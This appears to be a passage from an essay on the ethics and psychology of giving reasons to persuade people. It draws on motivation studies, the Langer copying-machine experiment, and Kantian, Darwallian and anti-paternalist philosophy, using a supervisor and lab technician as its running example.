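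Supplying the reason also carries a risk for the people who most need help. In *What if I can't* (2014), college students learned a trick for multiplying numbers in their heads, and some also read about how useful it was. Among the 62 students in the first study, this information helped those who expected to do well and hurt those who expected to do badly. In the second study, with 148 students, the researchers raised some participants' expectations before describing how useful the trick was, and the results again indicated that expectations mattered. These results are consistent with the fall in perceived competence found in the meta-analysis.

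Canning and Harackiewicz compared supplied and self-generated reasons in laboratory studies that also used a maths task. Students with little confidence benefited most from a combination of the two. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that the supplied reasons gave these students a starting point for finding their own. Asking a nervous trainee to explain the value of labelling from scratch could give them another task to fail at. As a compromise, some researchers have offered people a list of possible reasons to choose from.

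*Sometimes less is more* describes two studies that varied how many statements people had to write about the value of a subject. How easily the ideas came affected how valuable people thought the subject was. Even confident people can run out of reasons, and someone who struggles to think of a fifth use for statistics may decide that it isn't very useful.

The classroom evidence is mixed as well. *Utility Value Intervention Fails to Boost Student Motivation and Performance* reports a trial in two undergraduate psychology courses, where students were randomly assigned an exercise about either the usefulness of the material or managing stress. The usefulness exercise did not improve motivation or performance. People do seem to come up with reasons on their own. Flunger, Lilleholt and colleagues (2024), in *Testing self-supportive strategies to regulate autonomy and motivation*, surveyed 2,344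 people about strategies such as finding personal meaning in a dull task. In the first of their two studies, people who used such strategies more also reported much more intrinsic and internalized motivation. But a survey at a single point in time can't show whether finding reasons motivated people or whether people who were already motivated found more reasons.

It may matter who gives the reason. In *Effects of Providing a Rationale for Learning a Lesson on Students' Motivation*, Shin (2010) randomly assigned 59 students in an online course to hear former students explain the value of each module, to hear the instructors explain it, or to hear no rationale. Students in both rationale groups felt more autonomous as the course went on. Those who heard former students got the best final grades and were best at applying the ideas to real problems. But they felt less connected to their instructors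 over time, while those who heard the instructors felt more connected.

Former students may have seemed more trustworthy because they had nothing to gain from the answer, or they may have chosen more familiar examples. With about 20 people in each group, the difference in grades could also be due to chance. Shin, Ranellucci and Roseth later published the comparison as a journal article, *Effects of peer and instructor rationales on online students' motivation and achievement* (2017), which reported that both kinds of rationale raised students' interest and their sense that the material was useful.

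### Whether the reason has to be true

None of the model's features is truth. A reason can be specific, new, sympathetic and about the listener's health, and also false.

*Self-Regulating Interest* (Sansone, Wiebe and Morgan, 1999) describes a 1992 experiment in which Sansone and others gave people a boring task. Participants deliberately made the task more interesting if they had a reason to make the effort, in this case "an ostensible health benefit". The experimenters only needed participants to believe in the benefit. Making a task more interesting is different from accepting its value, but in both cases people can only respond to a reason as they understand it, so a convincing falsehood should work as well as the truth until they find out. If the supervisor invents a patient who died after a mix-up, the technician may label more carefully for months.

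### Whether the reason has to say anything

A famous experiment seems to show that a reason can work without any content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some heard it with "because I'm in a rush", and others with "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine. The researchers called the last version "placebic". They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

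| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of agreeing to a favour whenever it came with a reason, without considering what the reason was. For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, and the researchers thought the greater inconvenience had made people listen.

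Popular accounts often leave out the large favours and present "because" as a magic word. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out that compliance across small and large favours combined was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. That looks more like people paying some attention to content. The result for small favours also depends on few people, as 14 out of 15 agreed when given the empty reason and 9 out of 15 when given none. Gelman calculates that this gap of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, so it only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. The claim that the empty reason works for small favours but not large ones does not reach it. The design was also weakened because one of the two experimenters knew what the researchers hoped to find.

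Later experiments give little support to the idea that the word "because" is enough to make people comply. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three more experiments at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Both are phrased as reasons, so people must have been listening to the content. The next two experiments, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the 1978 result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the 1978 study famous. Folkes had changed some of the conditions and wording, so the experiments were not exact repeats.

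Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, tested the idea by text message. They asked 375 students, with an average age of 18, to wear a motion sensor every day for a week, and 280 chose to receive reminders. Some reminders gave a weak reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". According to a summary by the company Irrational Labs, the groups did not reliably differ in how long they wore the device.

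Even if the copying-machine result were solid, it would only concern whether people comply in the few seconds after a request. The study didn't measure whether they came to value letting strangers go first. The tae bo study is closer to testing acceptance, and in it a nearly empty reason did affect people, but through guilt.

### Whether listeners can tell what the speaker wants

Teachers often give reasons to get students to do as they are told. Vansteenkiste and colleagues warn that such teachers may come across as "steering, preaching, and pressuring". A teacher who really wants to help will take more care over how and when to give a reason, for instance by hearing complaints first or asking students what they think the task is for.

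They cite no experiment for this. The claim has two steps, and the evidence supports only the second. The first step, that a speaker's purpose shapes how they talk, is plausible, but the experiments here did not vary the speaker's purpose. The second step is that listeners react to how the speaker talks. The weaker effects of controlling rationales in the meta-analysis support this, as do the two recordings about cup stacking. *Autonomy-Supportive Practices*, a bibliography of self-determination research, also lists experiments from 2023 and 2024 on how listeners react to a controlling tone of voice.

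Some of the experiments suggest, however, that people can react to a speaker's manner independently of the speaker's purpose. St. Germain and colleagues wanted fast stacking from both of their groups, yet one group felt freer than the other. Students who read Jang's booklet, which contained an open request to try hard, still felt more autonomous than those who did not read it. In both cases people seem to have responded to the words themselves, regardless of what the researchers wanted.

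A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could pay some supervisors for every tube their technicians label, ask others only to make sure that the technicians understand the job, and let both speak freely. The technicians could then guess which kind of supervisor they had. If they guessed well, the researchers could replay the same words in a neutral voice to find out whether the technicians had relied on the wording or the tone. On present evidence, a supervisor who has learned to sound sympathetic but cares only about the number of labelled tubes might be impossible to tell from one who cares whether the technician agrees.

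## What Kantian respect asks of someone who gives reasons

A technician may never find out whether a sympathetic-sounding supervisor cares about anything beyond the number of labelled tubes. For Kantians the difference still matters, but not because one supervisor has warmer feelings than another. In *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), the philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that people take the charge of "using" someone very seriously but rarely agree about what it means. She rejects the common view that we avoid using people by having the right tone and manner. A shop assistant can serve a customer impersonally without wronging them, while a seducer can be charming throughout and still use the person they seduce.

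Kantians ask instead whether the other person is in a position to agree to what is really going on. Kant's best-known argument for this test concerns someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it.

### The false promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant's Formula of Humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By "humanity" Kant means the capacity that Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, describes as the power to decide on one's ends through rational choice. Because of the word "merely", the formula permits some uses of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that customers use waiters to get food and waiters use customers to get tips, usually without anyone doing wrong. In the same way, the supervisor uses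 the technician to get tubes labelled, and the technician uses the supervisor to earn a living.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagines someone short of money who borrows it by promising to repay, knowing they never will. He gives two arguments against this. The first is that if everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them, and they would no longer work. The second uses the Formula of Humanity. The lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", Kant writes, and so cannot share the end of the action. Kant doesn't explain why the lender cannot agree, but Korsgaard offers an explanation.

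The borrower asks for a loan but intends to keep the money. The lender agrees to the loan but has no chance to accept or refuse the borrower's actual plan, because they don't know about it.

A false promise works only on someone who takes it for a real one, so even a generous lender who would have handed over the money anyway cannot knowingly accept it. Korsgaard imagines a lender who sees through the promise but wants the borrower to have the money. If this lender says "never mind that nonsense" and hands over the cash, it becomes a gift. If they hand it over and keep quiet, they are only pretending to accept the promise.

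Korsgaard draws a general test from this. If you could no longer be doing the same thing once the other person knew what you were trying to do and had the power to stop you, they cannot agree to it. Agreement therefore requires knowledge of what is happening, which deception takes away, and some power over it, which coercion takes away.

For a similar reason, the lender can't share the borrower's end. The lender thinks they are helping the borrower to have the money for a week, but the borrower will keep it forever. Korsgaard says it makes no difference whether the lender would have minded, since the lender never got to choose.

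Suppose the supervisor invents a patient who died after a mix-up. The technician may well share the supervisor's ultimate aim of keeping patients safe, but they can't agree to being frightened with a made-up story, because the story only frightens someone who believes it. The good aim doesn't justify the deception, just as planning to spend a loan on cancer research wouldn't justify falsely promising to repay it.

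Korsgaard thinks lying is a special kind of wrong because it uses the listener's reason as a tool, as physical force uses a person's body. The liar works out what to say to get the decision they want. On this view, a bad reason-giver can treat someone as a thing while appearing to treat them as a person, since the technician who hears about the invented patient still weighs a reason and makes a decision.

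### Why possible consent

A simpler rule would be to treat people only in ways they have actually agreed to. O'Neill objects that actual consent is hard to interpret and may miss the part of a plan that matters morally. The lender, for example, consented only to a loan. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, adds that a "yes" can be spurious, and takes up O'Neill's suggestion to check whether the person had a real opportunity to say no. Judging by people's actual attitudes can also excuse too much. In an example from Korsgaard's earlier paper, you steal something from me that I was about to give you as a present. I may not be annoyed, but you have still used me.

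We could instead ask what a fully rational person would agree to. O'Neill rejects this too, because it would let us coerce people in the name of their more rational selves. A supervisor might decide that any rational technician would want to be scared into being careful, and never ask the actual technician.

O'Neill and Korsgaard therefore settle on possible consent, which depends on whether the other person is able to agree or refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several cases that are difficult for this view. A jogger who has collapsed can't consent to resuscitation by a passer-by, but the passer-by does nothing wrong. Some lost hikers, too embarrassed to ask for help, secretly follow a man who knows the way down a mountain. He can't choose whether to help them, but it seems harsh to say that they treat him merely as a means. Similar cases are difficult for actual consent too. If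 I stand where your body shades my eyes, I use you without your consent, but you have no grounds for complaint.

Fahmy (2023) concludes that we can't tell from consent alone whether I use you merely as a means. On Fahmy's account, I do so when my use of you violates a duty I owe you. Your consent matters where it could release me from that duty, as it can when I want to borrow your car. The drawback is that we have to know what our duties are before we can apply this test.

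These objections weaken possible consent more as a general theory of using people than as a standard for giving reasons. The passer-by and the hikers don't ask anyone for anything, but someone who gives a reason for a request is asking for the listener's agreement, so it always matters whether the listener is able to give it.

Being able to refuse may not be enough. In another case from the encyclopedia, a rich person offers to pay for the education of a poor woman's children if she becomes his slave. She understands the offer, and he doesn't threaten her, but many people think he would be merely using her if she accepted. Besides possible consent, O'Neill's own view requires us to take account of other people's particular capacities for reasoning and acting, and to help them with some of their ends. A supervisor who gives a new trainee a true but incomprehensible lecture on sample tracking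 hasn't lied, but has given the trainee little to reason with.

### Kant on persuasion

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant also distinguishes conviction from mere persuasion. A person is convinced when their grounds for a belief would hold for anyone capable of reasoning, and merely persuaded when they mistake something peculiar to them, such as a hope or a fondness for the speaker, for evidence. The two can feel the same, so Kant recommends testing the grounds on other people. A technician who wonders whether the supervisor's charm has swayed them could see whether the point about mix-ups also convinces a colleague who dislikes the supervisor.

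Elsewhere in the same book, in a passage that Korsgaard quotes, Kant writes that reason has "no dictatorial authority". Its verdict is the agreement of free citizens, each of whom must be able to object or even veto it. Korsgaard concludes that if you need someone's help, you should tell them the facts and ask for it. If you think they are making a mistake, you may argue with them, but you may not use tricks or force.

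Kant's harshest remarks about persuasion come in section 53 of the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which ranks poetry first among the arts. He says a poet openly plays with the imagination, while an orator uses some of the same techniques to win people over "before they have weighed the matter", which takes away the freedom of their verdict. Kant therefore recommends oratory for neither the courtroom nor the pulpit. In a footnote he admits that he enjoys a beautiful poem but reads even the best speeches with some distaste. He thinks speeches work on people as if they were machines, producing judgements that count for nothing once those people reflect calmly.

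Kant says that a good cause doesn't excuse an orator's tricks. The orator may get people to do something lawful, but they will have done it for the wrong reasons, and Kant thinks we should do what is right because it is right. The tricks also work equally well for bad causes, so listeners still suspect that someone is fooling them.

Kant still approves of clear ideas, lively illustrations and well-chosen words, and he admires Cicero's ideal of a good man who speaks well. Scholars disagree about how much rhetoric this allows. Leeten (2019), in *Kant and the Problem of "True Eloquence"*, describes Scott Stroud's view that Kant's work contains a non-manipulative rhetoric for moral education. Serck-Hanssen also gives vivid speech a role in moral education, since a speaker can make imagined cases seem real and so sharpen the listener's sense of right and wrong. Leeten is more cautious, arguing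 that Kant was attacking the rhetoric taught in German schools and universities. Johann Christoph Gottsched, the leading author of textbooks on that rhetoric, also claimed to teach a "true eloquence" founded on reason. In Leeten's reading, Kant objected to any system of techniques for moving an audience, even one with moral aims, and thought speech could properly have force only through the speaker's own character.

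If Leeten is right, Kant would have disliked a training course in how to sound sympathetic, even for kind supervisors. But one can object, as Kant does, to bypassing judgement without sharing his distrust of training. A supervisor who practises explaining mix-ups more clearly is learning a technique that makes the reason easier to weigh.

### What a speaker assumes about the listener

Kant mostly tells speakers what to avoid. Stephen Darwall, a contemporary philosopher, gives a fuller account of what speakers assume about their listeners. In a 1977 article, he distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or performance, and a technician can lose it by being careless. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when we decide how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. The supervisor owes it equally to careless and careful technicians.

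Darwall's later book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) develops the idea with the example of someone standing on your foot. You could tell them you are in pain and hope they see this as a bad thing they can stop, which would be a reason for anyone able to help. Or you could demand that they get off your foot, which gives them a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), Darwall calls reasons of this sort second-personal and argues that moral obligation, rights and the dignity of persons all involve them.

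Darwall told *ethic@* in an interview that when we make a claim on someone, we presuppose that we have the standing to make it. In 3:AM Magazine's *From the Second Person*, he points out that even the interviewer asking him questions assumes some authority to ask them and expects him to recognise it as a reason to answer. The speaker must also assume that the listener can understand the claim, judge whether it is legitimate and freely act on it, because otherwise the listener couldn't be answerable for ignoring it. Darwall concludes that anyone who makes a claim on another person already credits them with the same basic authority to make and answer claims. Khurana likewise finds reciprocity and equality built into this way of addressing people. This leaves open whether a machine can address anyone in this sense.

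A request with a rationale usually contains two sorts of reason. If a supervisor asks someone to label things to prevent mix-ups, the danger of mix-ups is a reason to label them even if the supervisor never mentions it. The request itself is a reason only because the supervisor has some standing to ask. A supervisor can misuse the first sort by exaggerating the danger, and the second by passing off an order as friendly advice.

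Darwall's argument is mainly about claims, so it supports the technician's right to answer the request more than their right to dispute the facts about mix-ups. According to the review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Darwall holds that moral demands rest on principles that free and rational people couldn't reasonably reject, but says little about which principles those are.

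### Five conditions

Kant never drew up rules for giving reasons. Taken together, though, these texts support five conditions on someone who gives a reason in order to persuade:

1. The speaker believes that the reason is true and that it really counts in favour of what they are asking.
2. The speaker offers the reason for the listener to assess.
3. The speaker could disclose what they are trying to do without defeating the attempt.
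4. The speaker accepts a refusal.
5. The listener may answer with reasons of their own, and the speaker will consider them.

The requirement that people believe the reasons they give has the firmest support, because it comes almost directly from Kant's example of the false promise. The reasons don't have to be true, since a supervisor who is honestly mistaken about mix-ups isn't deceiving anyone. But the supervisor must believe both the stated fact and that it is a reason. A supervisor who thinks the barcodes make mix-ups impossible can truthfully say that unlabelled tubes look identical, but would be offering this as a reason without believing it is one. Kantians disagree mainly about whether this requirement applies in emergencies.

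The requirement to offer reasons for assessment follows from the passage about free citizens and from Kant's complaint about orators who win people over before they have thought. It rules out deliberately rushing people, so "Sign now, you can read it later" violates it even if the contract is fair. Kantians can disagree about how much information a speaker must volunteer. Korsgaard, who is strict about this, thinks it is wrong to draw listeners' attention away from the reasons they ought to use, and she counts withholding something or tidying up an anecdote to get the right reaction as everyday temptations.

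The disclosure condition comes from Korsgaard's test, in which we imagine that the other person knows what we are doing. Kant proposes something similar in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he asks whether we could announce a plan publicly without ruining it. He was writing about law and politics, so applying the idea to conversation extends it. The condition doesn't require speakers to reveal every motive. Suppose the supervisor mentions mix-ups today because inspectors are coming on Monday. The supervisor could admit this, and the danger to patients would still be just as good a reason. But a supervisor who admitted inventing the dead patient to make someone more careful couldn't expect the story to keep persuading that person.

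This condition is more controversial than it looks. The lost hikers could have told the man they were following him, but the plan they chose depended on his not noticing. The philosopher Papadaki suggests adding that the other person must have a right to make the choice. This resolves the hikers' case, but disclosure is then no longer a test by itself, because we first need to know who has a right to what.

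Accepting a refusal is the most contested condition. O'Neill's account supports it because she thinks people can consent to an action only if they could avert it by dissenting. But Japa Pallikkathayil points out that Kant allows the police and courts to use force, and an arrested suspect can't avert the arrest by disagreeing. Likewise, if labelling is part of the job, the supervisor can still require it even if the technician finds the reason unconvincing.

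The condition is defensible in a narrower form. When the speaker is really making a request, a refusal should end the matter, without sulking or punishment. When the listener has no choice, the speaker should say so. "You have to do this, and here's why" is more respectful than "It's entirely up to you" from someone who plans to discipline anyone who refuses. A reason is still useful when the listener has no choice, because it lets the technician judge whether the rule is good and argue for changing it.

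The remaining condition is that the listener can give reasons in return. Korsgaard offers a foundation for this in the 1993 paper, where she argues that reasons are claims people make on themselves and each other, so the only possible reasons are ones we can share. If so, a speaker who gives reasons but won't hear any has misunderstood what a reason is. This theory is ambitious, and in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, de Maagt (2018) agrees with critics of the related claim that reasons are essentially public, but thinks Korsgaard has another argument for valuing other people's humanity.

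The condition doesn't depend on that theory. Kant says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that we have a duty to respect people even in their mistakes. We should suppose that an error contains some truth and look for it, rather than call the error absurd. If the technician says the barcodes already prevent mix-ups, the supervisor should check whether they do before repeating the speech.

### Lies that protect the listener

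If rational agency is so valuable, it seems we should sometimes lie to protect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from Derek Parfit in which a criminal called Brown will kill an innocent witness unless he comes to believe something false. You can save her by telling her the lie and letting her pass it on to Brown. If you explained the plan, she would lie too badly to fool him. She can't agree to your method, since it depends on her ignorance. But death would end her capacity to reason, so it seems odd to let her die out of respect for that capacity.

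Kantians have several replies. Korsgaard's best-known one concerns a different murderer, who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is at home. Kant said that you may not lie to him. Korsgaard argues that Kant's other main test, whether everyone could act as you do, permits the lie. The murderer hides his intentions and thinks you don't know what he is, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. The Formula of Humanity, however, forbids the lie. Korsgaard therefore treats that formula as an ideal for ordinary life, which we may depart from when living up to it would make us tools of evil.

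Wood (2011) instead appeals to Kant's definition of a "lie" as an untruth that violates a duty, especially a duty of right. For Kant, an intentional untruth that violates no such duty is a "falsification", which may or may not be wrong. So Kant's ban on lying is narrower than it sounds, but we still have to work out which falsifications are acceptable.

Neither reply settles Parfit's case. Korsgaard defends lying to people who are deceiving or threatening someone, and the witness has done neither. To cover the witness, her exception would have to include innocent people caught up in someone else's wrongdoing. That seems to me a reasonable reading of "evil circumstances", but Korsgaard doesn't argue for it.

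A more basic reply is that respecting agency differs from producing as much of it as possible. In the 1993 paper, Korsgaard imagines a theory on which only keeping promises has value. If that value could be added up across people, you would have to break your own promise whenever doing so made five other people keep theirs. Korsgaard thinks lying to make other people behave well has a similar fault, because it treats them as inferior creatures whom the liar must manage. Similarly, you might hide things from a new friend to win their trust, but the two of you can trust each other only if you eventually stop calculating what to tell them.

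Careful labels may save a real patient, but that doesn't justify inventing one, because the supervisor isn't facing a murderer, has time to explain, and can say true things about mix-ups. Some philosophers accept that treating a person merely as a means can be permissible when no honest alternative exists and many lives are at stake, though there is always a strong reason against it. Kant wouldn't have agreed, but their view fits cases like Parfit's better than an absolute ban does.

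Korsgaard argues that advance permission doesn't get around the problem, because agreeing to remain uninformed is different from agreeing to be deceived. A patient can tell a doctor, "Don't tell me if I'm fatally ill, even if I ask." But if the patient later asks, they can't be sure that the answer is true, so the doctor's reassurance has lost much of its power to deceive.

### Smiles, stories and tone of voice

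Korsgaard writes that trying to control someone "by any means except an appeal to reason" treats them as a mere means. Read literally, this could condemn much ordinary behaviour, such as smiling when asking for a favour, lowering your voice to calm a frightened child or making tea before a difficult conversation. None of these is an argument, but most are harmless or kind.

A Kantian can point out that Korsgaard is talking about attempts to control people, and someone who smiles while asking for help usually isn't trying to make refusal impossible. Most of these habits also still work when the person admits the reason for them. Saying "I made tea because I thought this might be hard to talk about" doesn't spoil the gesture, and may even help.

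Korsgaard sees that the problem is deeper, because every argument has to be presented somehow. If a listener loves or admires the speaker, even a plain statement has an influence that the facts alone wouldn't have. She finds a possible answer in Plato, who considers whether a teacher may use their attractiveness to draw a student's attention to good reasons, rather than to distract the student from a lack of them. Kant's approval of lively illustrations fits this answer. A supervisor who holds up two identical unlabelled tubes makes the danger vivid, and the technician can see for themselves that it is real. But if the supervisor weeps over the tubes so that the technician feels too guilty to mention the barcodes, the weeping interferes with the technician's judgement.

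The distinction won't sort every case. Flattery may give a nervous trainee the confidence to think clearly, or it may make them reluctant to disagree, and the supervisor may not know which. Kant's remark about calm reflection offers a test. If the trainee would still accept the reason the next morning, after the flattery had worn off, the flattery probably did their judgement little harm. Korsgaard's sentence is too strong if it covers every non-rational influence. The Kantian objection is more convincing when limited to influence that replaces or obstructs the listener's own assessment.

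## How giving good reasons can still be disrespectful

Philosophers who write about paternalism have often assumed that a speaker does nothing wrong if they give true and relevant reasons, say openly what they want and leave the decision to the listener. John Stuart Mill, as Cholbi (2016) reads him, rules out compulsion and control but allows people to reason with others, persuade them and entreat them. *Paternalistic persuasion* (Fleisje, 2023) discusses a more recent example from Seana Shiffrin. Someone asks an acquaintance for help building shelves, and the acquaintance thinks the person asking should practise doing it themselves. Shiffrin says a flat refusal would be paternalistic but a refusal with reasons would not, because the reasons appeal to the other person's judgement.

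In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher George Tsai argues that this assumption is wrong. Tsai describes paternalism as behaviour that aims at another person's good but treats them like a child, or like someone who can't be trusted to look after themselves. Someone can behave this way even when the reasons they give are accurate, such as a table of salaries.

### Peter, Claire and a month to decide

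Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, quotes Tsai's main case. Peter's daughter Claire has just received offers from law schools and philosophy PhD programmes and has a month to choose. Peter thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that Claire will consider everything she should. That evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, job market forecasts and accounts of what each profession is like for women. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to her changing his mind.

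Tsai thinks three things together make Peter's treatment of Claire paternalistic. Peter acts out of concern mixed with distrust of her judgement, he conveys to her that she is "insufficiently capable of canvassing or weighing reasons" for herself, and he deprives her of an opportunity to engage with those reasons independently.

Peter trusts Claire to follow the statistics he shows her, but not to find and weigh such reasons without him. Tsai accepts that anyone who uses rational persuasion relies on the listener to draw the right conclusion. But following reasons that someone else has laid out is easier than finding them and working out which ones matter. Tsai also separates distrust of a person's judgement from distrust of their will. Someone who keeps reminding a smoker about lung cancer probably doubts the smoker's will, because the smoker already knows the facts.

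The timing makes both the insult and the intrusion worse. If Claire had to reply by midnight and had never looked up what philosophers earn, Peter might bring her the figures only because she had run out of time to find them. But she has a month left, so she can reasonably infer that he doesn't expect her to look. She can still check every figure and choose philosophy, but because her father spoke first, she can no longer find out what she would have thought of the choice on her own.

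The intrusion is still an insult to Claire, even if it looks fairly small because she still has four weeks and, as an adult, can put the folder in a drawer.

Galley objects that distrust, how people convey it and the intrusion all come in degrees. If Peter thought only that Claire might have missed a useful article, presented it with some humility and was ready to hear her case for philosophy, he would do little wrong. Galley concludes that Tsai's conditions aren't enough to make persuasion objectionable. The example may not support that conclusion, because suspecting that someone has missed an article is different from thinking them incapable, and this milder Peter may not meet Tsai's conditions at all. But Galley is right that some distrust comes with nearly every attempt to persuade. Offering someone evidence would have little point if you were sure they had already found it and weighed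 it correctly.

Keeping quiet can be disrespectful too. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready, but he decides she is a lost cause and says nothing. Galley considers this paternalistic because David has judged Rebecca unable to respond to reasons he will give his audience. He should instead assume that she has made a mistake, as anyone might, and that she could correct it.

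The case is more complicated because Peter is Claire's father. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai argues that shared history, mutual knowledge and trust can make interference acceptable, and even admirable, when it would be wrong from a stranger. But doubts about our competence can also hurt more when they come from people close to us. For example, you may mind more when an in-law tells you that you need to save more money than when an official announces that Americans do.

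### What exactly Peter did wrong

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be objectionable but disagrees about why. Davis takes Tsai to say that such persuasion is wrong because it undermines the value of the agent's life, whereas Davis thinks it is wrong because it goes against the agent's will.

In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, which roughly means that it interferes in someone's inquiry to improve what they know or believe. Peter has interfered only with how Claire finds out about two careers. He hasn't turned down the philosophy offers on her behalf or threatened to stop paying her rent. Bondy also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so,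 we may learn more from the case about persuading badly than about persuasion itself.

Davis's and Tsai's accounts differ on two variations of the story. Suppose Claire had asked Peter that afternoon for everything he could find, and he brought it while privately thinking she would never manage alone. On Davis's account, she has little to complain about, since she got what she wanted. On Tsai's account, Peter could still be at fault if his manner revealed what he thought of her, although it would be hard to say that he intruded. Suppose instead that Claire had asked everyone to leave her alone for a fortnight, and Peter, who thinks her judgement is excellent, sent her an article because he was excited about it. This isn't paternalism by Tsai's conditions, because Peter has no distrust of her to convey, but it is objectionable by Davis's standard because she had asked to be left alone.

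Bondy's view matters most if Peter behaves better. He could bring the same figures on the same evening, but set out the case for philosophy just as fairly and be ready to change his mind if Claire had a good answer. That would be much closer to ideal persuasion, so Bondy's criticism of the original case would no longer apply. Tsai could still object that Peter came too early.

Davis's account has a practical advantage, because Claire can tell Peter what she wants, whereas she may never learn his motives. But listeners often haven't said what they want. In the original story, Claire has neither invited nor refused advice, so Peter has to guess, and one of his few clues is that she has a month left.

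### Beliefs that people have a stake in

Claire had not yet made up her mind, but respectful persuasion is harder when the listener already holds the opposite view and has a lot at stake. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that for many political beliefs, a persuader has only three options, all disrespectful. "Prima facie" means that other facts can defeat the objection, such as the listener's informed consent. In many cases, though, the persuader may be justified and still owe the listener an apology.

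Suppose a man doubts climate change, as do his family, neighbours and church. His opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but he could lose his friends if he changed it. A persuader who shows him temperature records and ignores this risk is insensitive, because the man is using his belief to hold on to his community, which is a permissible aim, and the persuader is interfering with it. If the persuader says, "You only believe that to fit in at church," they are being uncivil, because they attack his standing as someone who thinks for himself. The remaining option is to take his motives into account without mentioning them, perhaps by telling friendly stories that keep him from feeling threatened. This is kinder and often works better, but Marshall calls it manipulative because the persuader is managing the man's psychology and hiding this from him.

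Marshall's example of manipulation is a technique that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested on voters' doorsteps. Canvassers listened without judging, told stories and encouraged voters to draw their own conclusions about transgender people or undocumented immigrants. Conversations of about ten minutes shifted opinion by several percentage points, and the shift lasted several months. Marshall objects that the canvassers seemed open-minded although their assigned goal was to change the voter's attitude, and that they never disclosed their training. Marshall thinks the cause may well justify the technique, but that a voter who found out could still reasonably resent it.

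The trilemma rests on two psychological assumptions. The first is that people maintain many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping friends or thinking well of themselves, rather than because of the evidence. The second is that they, or people around them, treat those beliefs as a sign that the believer reasons well.

There is fair evidence for part of the first assumption. Marshall cites a large replication that found a "robust effect" of social identity on how people evaluate evidence, but did not confirm that the bias is greater in people who are good with numbers. By contrast, Alexander Coppock found that information moves people's political views slightly whatever their party, in studies that tried to avoid cues about group identity. Even if identity affects how people read evidence, it doesn't follow that they hold their beliefs *largely* for personal reasons,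 and Marshall admits that those reasons may be fairly weak in many cases.

There is less evidence for the second assumption. The obvious test would be to measure how people react when someone dismisses their political views, but Marshall knows of no study that does this. The best substitute is a survey in which American liberals and conservatives tended to see each other as more unintelligent than immoral. The survey covers what people think of their opponents, so we can only infer from it how much their own views support their self-esteem.

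Marshall may also make the choice between incivility and manipulation too stark. A persuader could say, "My friends all agree with me, so I've probably been too easy on my own side, and I wonder if that happens to you." Marshall replies that persuaders who admit they hold their view mainly for personal reasons can hardly argue for it in good faith. But people can admit that their friends influence them without admitting that friendship is the main reason for their view.

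The trilemma doesn't apply to most requests to do something dull. A technician's friendships don't depend on a belief about sample tubes, so the supervisor can talk about mix-ups without endangering those friendships. It might be different for someone who has built a reputation over twenty years for never needing the labels.

### Whether to ask first

If an argument can leave people so much worse off, perhaps we should ask before making one. Stevens and Casey, in *Asking before Arguing?*, take this idea seriously because people can't choose what to believe. Once a listener has understood an argument, it may change their mind whether they like it or not, and one changed belief can alter many others. But people can control what they expose themselves to. Stevens and Casey give the example of someone who refuses to hear evidence of a partner's unfaithfulness because their country's laws make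 it impossible to leave the partner.

But a rule of always asking permission first would defeat itself. "May I give you an argument for moving house?" already tells the listener that there is one, which might influence them. Stories and expressions of feeling influence people too, so we would need permission for those as well, and then permission to ask for permission, and we could never say anything.

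Stevens and Casey think ordinary arguments don't need consent because listeners know to be wary of them. Someone who openly argues presents a claim as a reason, and listeners know that a claim presented this way may be a bad reason. The argument puts some pressure on them to accept its conclusion, but it also prompts them to check it. A story can change someone's mind without prompting them to check.

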